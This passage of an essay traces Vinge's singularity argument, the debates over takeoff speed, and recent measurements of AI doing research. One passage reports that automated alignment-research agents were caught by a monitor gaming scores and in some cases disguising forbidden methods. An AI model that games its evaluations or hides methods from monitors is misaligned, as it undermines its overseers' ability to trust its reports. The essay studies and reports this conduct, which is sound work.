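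Another limit comes from computer science. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists had proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, and even cases of modest size would need impossible amounts of time and memory. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans might achieve any goal that a human could state and objectively measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals they could not achieve.

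AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since added an example from chaos theory. In a game of pinball, any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, no intelligence can predict its path much further.

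Limits of this kind show that we can know something about the world after the singularity, but they tell us little of what people want to know. Nielsen admitted that they were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or society. A limit is also safe to base predictions on only if someone has proved it. Many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that certain logic puzzles become exponentially harder as they grow. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it.

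### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge softened his position in his reply to Hanson. He wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. People are conscious of only a small part of what their own minds do. A superhuman might be similar, with a conscious part no deeper than a human's and a vast unconscious part that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge took this idea from Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a community of many simpler agents. People could perhaps understand the agent at the top about as well as they understand one another, even if they could not follow how its intuitions arose.

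Hanson accepted the concession and wrote on September 7 that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", so he turned to how fast the changes would come. On September 16 Vinge repeated his two claims and added that they left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". He liked to speculate about that world, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so.

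Hanson gave up on the discussion the same day. He wrote that he had assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the timing and speed of the change but treated them as separate from the concept and would not defend them.

The verdict is a little harsh. The claim that we would understand less is a real one, and Hanson's own argument about abstraction gives some reason to doubt it. But Hanson was right that Vinge's cautious version left very little that anyone could check. Vinge also did not stick to that version. He used the flatworm comparison nine years later, and in 2008 he told Orban that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

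### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky later worked out what someone can know about a smarter agent, and named the result "Vingean uncertainty". It begins with the problem in Campbell's rejection letter, that an author cannot write out the thoughts of a mind greater than the author's own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not foresee its moves, but they could still expect it to win. As a chess program improves, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more confident that it will win.

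LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue:

1. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. With 20 legal moves and no idea which is best, the observer can give each one 5%.
2. RandomBlue, in the same position, picks a move at random with exactly those probabilities.
3. The observer therefore has the same expectations about the next move of both programs.
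4. The observer nonetheless expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

Suppose that on each turn the observer unknowingly gives a total probability of 10% to moves that are really blunders. Deep Blue recognizes and avoids them. RandomBlue has a 90% chance of avoiding them on any one turn, but only about a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of avoiding them for 40 turns. To the observer, a strange move by Deep Blue also probably means that it has seen something good, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably just bad. The observer reacts differently to the two only because the observer cannot calculate every line of play to its end.

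The example shows that people can know something about what will happen without being able to foresee the details. But it is an unusually easy case, because the observer knows the rules and knows that Deep Blue is designed to win. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be confident that it will not reach out and upset the board. A superhuman mind acting in the wider world would not be confined to a board, and people might not know its goals. According to LessWrong, people could still learn something even about an alien machine of unknown purpose. If they found superconducting cables inside it, they could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, though they might still have no idea whether it was dangerous.

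Mathematicians are often in a similar position when they believe a statement they cannot prove. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implied that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on a certain class of problems with random inputs. Aaronson had been right about the conclusion for 17 years without finding a proof when an AI proved the conjecture in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

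### A spanning-tree algorithm

A result from the same month partly tests whether people can understand ideas they failed to come up with themselves. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved a problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Suppose a cable between towns A and B costs 1, one between B and C costs 2, and one between A and C costs 3. The cheapest way to connect all three towns is to build the first two cables, for a total of 3. In a network with millions of possible cables, a computer needs a method that finds the cheapest set without trying every combination.

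A linear-time method does work proportional to the size of the network. No method can do fundamentally better, since it must at least read the costs. According to Aaronson, the best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. α grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. The gap had no practical importance, but it had frustrated theorists for decades. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

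Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. The simplifying is the best evidence that they understood it, because people who simplify a proof usually have to see which parts matter and why, while a computer can check a proof one line at a time without anyone understanding it. Three people could therefore understand a solution that specialists had failed to find for decades, which supports Hanson's view that a mind can follow ideas it could not have produced.

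Other researchers have had the same experience. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on another spanning-tree problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of an algorithm, and the authors replaced its complicated construction with a simpler one. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger theorem was true and proposed an approach. The authors studied the approach, then wrote a proof with a substantially different structure.

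None of this tests whether the world after a singularity can be known. Nobody has shown that Astra surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect, as Vinge's 2007 definition requires. People chose the problem and knew what would count as a solution. Astra learned from human writing and gave its answer in the language of human mathematics, which a mind less like ours might not do. The three papers are also a biased sample, because researchers are unlikely to put their names on a proof they cannot follow.

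Outside that sample, understanding has come more slowly. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in the blog post *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked toward it for much of her career, called the proof's central construction "alien craziness" and could not read the paper without help from an AI. Aaronson then announced that she would explain the construction in a two-hour technical talk on November 4, four weeks after the post.

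The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, will probably take much longer to understand. Anthropic's models produced it as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and wonders how many more such results will arrive in the meantime. People might understand each proof and still fall further behind every month. Vinge described something similar in 2007, when he blamed a growing number of missed insights on the failure of "merely human minds to keep up".

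## Why progress might run away, and why it might not

How far people fall behind depends on how fast progress becomes. Vinge expected it to become very fast once superhuman minds were doing the work. In 1993 Vinge argued for this by comparing technology with evolution, and his argument has four premises:

1. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each new design by letting real creatures live or die.
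2. People can imagine what would happen if they tried something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.
3. Machines will be able to run such tests much faster than human brains can.
4. Minds with that ability will create still more intelligent minds, and each generation will need less time than the one before.

If only the first three premises are true, progress speeds up once. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than people but never built a successor might greatly speed up research, which would then continue at the new pace. Only the fourth premise makes progress keep speeding up, and Vinge defended it mainly by saying he saw no reason why it should be false.

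In 1998 Vinge told Bostrom that he was arguing "mostly by analogy with past progress". The analogy rests on a single case, since the step from natural selection to human thought has happened only once. It also leaves out an advantage of natural selection, which tests designs in the real world and so doesn't depend on a correct model of physics. A wing that works in someone's imagination or in a computer simulation may still fail in the air. Faster minds would therefore help most in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can do all the testing, and least where someone has to build a thing and wait to see what it does.

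### Faster minds and better minds

The third premise requires only weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through a year in 32 seconds. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks would be 38,000 years for the mind.

Speed alone may not be enough for the fourth premise. At that speed, Vinge's dog would live its thousand years in less than nine hours and might still gain no human insight. He added that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first and then ran it fast. So a fast human mind could set off a runaway only if it reached strong superhumanity, by rewiring itself or building something better.

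Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, used Vinge's dog example against him. More expected weak superhumanity to follow easily from human-level AI, but saw no reason why strong superhumanity should. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists had not yet used theirs to make anyone fundamentally smarter. An AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can achieve the same by dividing up the work.

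The comparison slightly understates the advantages of machines. Programmers can copy software a thousand times, change one connection in each copy and see which copy does best, which scientists cannot do with a brain. Minds that were software could run such experiments on themselves. This makes the fourth premise more plausible, though it doesn't show how much better each new mind would be.

### Hours or years

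Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (*Analog*, June 1983) as an example of a hard takeoff, the kind that might take less than 100 hours. In the story, a researcher injects himself with cells that he has made intelligent, and they transform him and then begin to spread. Because the story is fiction, it is not evidence that a takeoff could happen that fast.

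Vinge thought a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or even as a marketing success. His grimmest version, sketched in 1998, was an arms race between two countries with military programs to build a superhuman mind. Each believes that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks.

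Vinge found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, because it would start like an earthquake and nobody could plan for it. Even so, in September 1998, he made what he called a foolish bet and ranked a very hard takeoff as the most probable outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. Stewart Brand wrote in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of Vinge's 2007 talk, that Vinge still expected AIs to soar past people "with shocking suddenness".

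Recent writers often imagine something slower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that fits years of AI progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because an improved program can be used in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires new factories that take years to build. A transition of several months would fall between Vinge's two cases.

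### Easy improvements come first

Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might appear and transform the world sometime in the next billion years. Vinge expected the minds within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. When Hanson and More questioned the speed, Vinge only repeated his comparison with evolution.

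Hanson also examined what a runaway assumes. He pictured an engineer whose only task is to make himself 1% smarter, over and over. If the first improvement takes a month, the second takes slightly less because the engineer is now smarter, and the times shrink fast enough for infinitely many improvements to fit into 101 months. This works only if every improvement is as hard as the last. If each is 1% harder than the one before, every improvement takes a month and the engineer gets smarter by a steady 1% a month, while at 2% harder, progress slows.

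Hanson expected further improvements to get harder because people make the easy ones first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades computers made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems got harder as well.

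Moore's law is the closest example to Vinge's case, since engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. Damien Sullivan made this point in the 1998 discussion, and saw no reason why the loop should become explosive instead of exponential. But people were still part of that loop. If people do half the work on a new chip, even infinitely fast computers can only halve the time it takes. A loop without people might behave differently, but the history of chip design cannot show whether it would.

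Hanson's other objection was that a one-time gain in ability need not raise the rate of growth. If everyone could suddenly calculate twice as fast, many things would become cheaper to produce and the world economy would jump to a higher level. It would not necessarily grow faster every year from then on. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved, whether those are brains or computers, and he found two problems with this in the historical record:

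- Until about a century ago, growth had been speeding up for a hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster.
- Over the following century computers became vastly faster, but growth hardly sped up.

Hal Finney replied that many things affect growth, and that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If their power kept increasing, they would be doing most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might only keep pace with computing power and double every two years or so. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, but Hanson was not sure it would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

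### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More accepted that progress would accelerate, but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superhuman mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He also pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around them.

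That evidence is about how quickly the rest of the economy adopts a new technology. It is less relevant to minds designing better minds, which could happen inside a single company. Waiting for experiments, however, would slow both. To a mind a million times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to last for millennia. Such a mind would presumably do all it could to avoid the wait, but any step it could not speed up would limit its progress.

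*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) turns this objection into an economic model. AI research takes thinking and computing power, and much of the computing power goes into experiments. If extra thinking can easily replace experiments, an explosion through better software alone looks at least possible. If it cannot, a fixed amount of computing power puts an upper limit on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also set one off, which the authors find fairly implausible.

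Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected in the language of equations. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that there are always such terms. He had in mind technical failures, power cuts and the anger of everyone left behind. The curve f(t) = 1/(10 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 10, shows what a resistive term does. At every moment the slope of this curve is the square of its height:

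f′ = f²

Now subtract a small resistance:

f′ = f² − f³/1000

When f is 0.1, the resistance reduces growth by one ten-thousandth, which is too little to notice. When f is 500, it cuts growth in half, and as f approaches 1,000, growth comes to a stop. Benford was therefore right that resistance removes the infinity, but f still rises almost ten-thousandfold, and the early part of the curve looks the same as before. How far progress goes depends on the strength of the resistance, which he did not estimate.

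Vinge never claimed that progress would be infinite, but he suspected that some limits people consider fixed were only misconceptions. He disagreed that superhumans would depend on the people they had left behind, because he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. He did not explain how they could build it in a few days, as a hard takeoff seems to require.

Vinge offered More an argument against his own position, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this imaginary rule, the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would add the same amount to performance, so a thousandfold increase in power would add about ten equal steps and a millionfold increase about twenty. Machines might then never reach human intelligence. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and admitted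 that he had not defined "effectiveness" for software.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 Chalmers restated the case for an intelligence explosion without the comparison with evolution. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument then runs:

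1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to halt the research, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers also allowed far more time than Vinge. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Someone could accept the whole argument and still reject a hard takeoff.

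Chalmers's case for the second step helps to answer More. He expected people to create AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction is not extendible, because parents produce human-level intelligence all the time but would not have cleverer children if they became better at reproducing. A more accurate copy of a brain need not be smarter than the original either. Programs and learning methods, however, usually leave room for improvement.

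The third step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine builds a better one, as Good expected.

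Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought the thesis had some plausibility. He argued that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design, and contrasted Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. A single famous success is weak support for a general rule, and Turing also built on other people's mathematics. Chalmers also noted that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, since it may succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

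Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only become faster, much as Vinge distinguished strong superhumanity from weak. Either can happen without the other, and large gains in speed could partly offset diminishing returns. Chalmers also thought machines might become much better at programming without improving much at other things people care about, such as science or making peace. But he thought the most likely reason an explosion would fail was that people or machines did not want it or actively prevented it.

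### A model of the feedback

Whether progress runs away depends on two things: how much extra research better machines can do, and how much harder the remaining problems become. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists combine the two in one equation. Let S be the level of technology, here the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The computing power stays fixed, and AI does all the research. Two numbers then determine what happens:

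- **a** is the return to effort. Doubling the research effort multiplies progress by 2^a. Usually a is less than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work.
- **b** is how fast problems get harder. Each time S doubles, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement than before, smaller by a factor of 2^b.

With a fixed team of human researchers, growth always slows down, because the problems get harder and the effort stays the same. If the team suddenly became twice as capable, growth would speed up for a while, but the boost would fade. This agrees with Hanson's point about one-time gains. When AI does the research, however, doubling S also doubles the research effort, and the percentage by which S grows each year becomes

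growth rate = k × S^(a−b)

where k is a constant that sets the initial pace.

If a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, then a − b = 0.2. When S doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.7, or 1.62, and the harder problems divide it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the two values are swapped, a − b = −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

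| Doublings completed | Growth in S | Total time if a − b = 0.2 | Total time if a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| 20 | About a million times | 7.2 years | 101 years |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 7.7 years | Never |

In the first case, the doubling times of 1, 0.87, 0.76 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.8706), or about 7.7 years, so S would become infinite on a definite date. In the second case, growth slows but never stops, and the twentieth doubling takes about 14 years. If a and b are equal, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential.

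The two cases look almost the same after two doublings, although only one ends in a runaway. Small errors in measuring a and b can therefore reverse the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the equivalent of a/b at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a margin of error that includes both cases.

Even the first case is not the hard takeoff Vinge feared. By the time the last 100 hours before the infinite point begin, S has grown by a factor of more than a hundred trillion, and people have had over seven years of accelerating progress as a warning. A takeoff without warning would need something the equation leaves out, such as machines suddenly gaining a single missing ability that lets them do all the work that still required people.

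### Why the curve stops short of infinity

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in the infinite point. As with a singularity in physics, the equation must stop working before that point is reached. One reason is that S may have a ceiling. Machines could run out of useful training data, reach the limits of their type of chip or program, or approach the physical limits on computing with the energy available.

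A less familiar limit is the time each trip around the feedback loop takes. The equation assumes that every improvement helps immediately, but one AI has to finish building the next before the next can start work. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, a step can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better training methods, or decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine.

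Ord proves that growth can reach infinity only if the time around the loop shrinks toward zero fast enough. Infinitely many loops fit into about 1.64 years if they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, but loops that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total time grows without limit. Moravec had noticed this difference when he wrote equations for Vinge's singularity. If the loop has any minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity, however large each improvement is.

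Suppose that in the first case above each trip around the loop doubles S, and that no trip can take less than a month. After about 18 doublings and a little over seven years, S is about 250,000 times its starting level and the doubling time has fallen to a month. The equation predicts infinitely many doublings in the next 7.7 months, but the one-month minimum allows only seven. S therefore keeps doubling every month until it approaches a ceiling and levels off. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible, in which progress speeds up, continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and then flattens.

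Whether S can become infinite also depends on what it measures. If a machine stops making mistakes at one kind of task, its average time between mistakes on that task becomes infinite, but it may be no better at anything else. Progress can also be dangerously fast without approaching infinity on any measure. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times faster and never speeds it up further, so each year brings a decade's worth of progress.

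## Artificial intelligence as the trigger

A runaway needs machines that can do research, and artificial intelligence is the most direct way to get them. In 1993 Vinge put it first on his list of triggers. He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. Computer hardware improves until it matches the human brain.
2. Researchers work out the software by trial and error, which takes so long that the hardware pulls well ahead of the brain.
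3. One of their experiments produces a mind of human quality.
4. Superhuman minds soon follow, because anyone who can build a mind equal to a person's can probably build a better one.

Vinge thought the third step would come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that the team had only been "tweaking some parameters".

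### Two arguments that machines cannot think

Vinge named two people whose arguments, if valid, might mean the singularity would never happen. One was the philosopher John Searle. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers so good that everyone outside thinks he is fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the man's position, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if the man does not.

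Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that a computer could give the right answers without understanding them. The outcome hardly matters to Vinge's trigger, because the answers are equally good either way, and a machine could count as having designed a better machine even if it understood nothing. If Searle is right, such machines might never be "awake", as Vinge put it in 1993, but they could still set off a runaway.

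The other was the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, whose argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) is the more serious one for Vinge because it limits what machines can do. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931:

1. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove.
2. A mathematician who understands the rules can see that this statement is true.
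3. If the mathematician's own thinking followed such rules, as a computer program does, the mathematician could not see it.
4. So mathematical insight is not computation, and no program can fully reproduce it.

Most logicians reject the second step. The statement is sure to be true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those of a human mind. People also make mistakes, so their rules may not be consistent.

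The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models does not refute Penrose's logic, because a computer can check every line of it by fixed rules, and Penrose never denied that fixed rules lead to many theorems. But the proof removes most of the argument's force against Vinge. A singularity requires machines that can outdo mathematicians at the problems mathematicians actually work on, and machines have now solved one of the most famous of those. Even if some truths are open only to human insight, this has not visibly limited the machines.

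### How much a brain computes

The third doubt was about hardware. Estimates at the 1992 workshop put the largest computers at a thousand to ten billion times less powerful than the brain. One of the papers Vinge cited for the highest estimate modeled the protein scaffolding inside a neuron as a network that processes information.

The fastest computers of 1992 could do very roughly 10¹¹ operations per second. If the brain is a thousand times as powerful, it does about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and if it is ten billion times as powerful, it does about 10²¹. A single H100, a chip widely used for AI, does about 10¹⁵ at the low precision that AI needs. One chip therefore exceeds the lowest estimate. Matching the highest would take about a million chips, and AI companies now buy them on that scale.

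Nobody has settled how much computing a neuron does. Vinge needed the answer in 1993 to guess when machines would be able to do the work of human minds, but it matters less now because researchers can measure how well machines do that work.

### AI that designs experiments

AI research itself is the work that matters most for a runaway. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the code at those companies.

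Newer models also speed up the people who use them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organization METR, participants had eight working hours to make an AI training program run faster. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a small example of AI improving AI, with people still involved.

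Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call "research taste". It includes choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests all of these except the choice of problems. It splits the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. Because every Researcher has the same Coder, the test mostly separates taste from programming skill.

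Each Researcher gets 40 hours of the chip's time to work on a problem. The eight problems cover subjects such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to play the Researcher under the same limits, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the AI reaches it in 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2.

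GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. OpenAI's later model o1 had 0.07, meaning the experts needed about 7% of its chip time to match its final results. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

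Vinge's picture of a sudden awakening does not fit this record. The earlier models could already do some research, though poorly, and the later ones improved gradually. Their rate of improvement changed in December 2025.

The same study shows no such change in the quality of the models' final results, which has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, regardless of how much of the 40 hours the models used. At current rates, models become about 29 times more efficient in the time their final results take to become twice as good. They now reach an expert's level much sooner, but their lead over the expert at the end of the 40 hours is growing far more slowly than their efficiency.

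Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found no new components in any of them. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. The problems may not have required inventions, or 40 hours of chip time may have been too little for one to show a benefit. AI has produced new ideas elsewhere, such as those behind the spanning-tree algorithm.

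The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also did worse when they could not see their scores. On four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when it had to work out for itself how to measure success, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop.

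### AI that trains other AI

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that ran the whole research process. The agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan its next attempt.

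Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior each method closed on three to five tests. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the method brings no improvement on even one test. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

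On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved behavior on the hidden test. When Chen and colleagues then tried methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, those methods kept their benefit.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the ten problems from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

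Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each problem and only the best result counted. With that many attempts, some of the winning margin will be luck. Still, machines have a real advantage in being able to make so many attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

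A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had simply trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in some it had tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of these attempts became a reported result.

One further experiment comes closer to Good's chain of machines that improve machines. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had been through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%. The fully trained version that Anthropic released scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger successor. But this work improved the successor's behavior, not its intelligence, so it is not yet the step that Good and Vinge described.

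### Judging ideas without a test

In both studies the AI got a score soon after each experiment. Much research has no such score, and someone has to judge whether an idea is promising before spending months on it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. From the most confident ratings they built 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferable. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time.

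The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. These models are apparently still bad at predicting which proposals safety researchers will like, even though they can prove famous conjectures.

Scoring close to chance on *TASTE* is not quite the same as being bad at research, because the right answers are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Before they talked to one another, the human researchers agreed only 53% of the time, also close to chance. Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight, against their instructions, to how well each proposal answered its question. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

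Poor judgment of this kind might not prevent a runaway. Much of the work of making AI more capable produces quick scores, such as how well a model predicts text or how fast a program runs, but the work of making it safe often does not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to trust a dangerous system, even without trying to deceive anyone, because people would miss the agents' errors. Chen and colleagues also worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI may therefore be able to speed up its own development before people can trust it to judge where that development should go.

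### Estimates of the returns

AI that does research well will not necessarily set off a runaway, because the research problems also get harder. Tadepalli estimates the balance between these two effects at 1.07, which is too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether a runaway would occur.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. One possible outcome in the model is a "taste-only singularity", in which better choice of experiments is enough by itself to keep progress speeding up. The new doubling time raised the probability of this outcome from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

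Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that taste improves as quickly in leading companies' research as it did on eight problems with one chip and fast, reliable scores, and that the recent trend lasts. When they compared taste with an index of general capability, they found that the multiplier had doubled every 15.7 points before December 2025 and every 4.6 points since. Less than a year of data supports the faster rate, and a return to the slower one would remove most of the reason for the higher probability.

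Like Tadepalli's estimate, the 88% figure is some evidence for a runaway, but not strong evidence, because it depends on a trend continuing well beyond the conditions in which anyone has measured it.

### Whether computing power sets a limit

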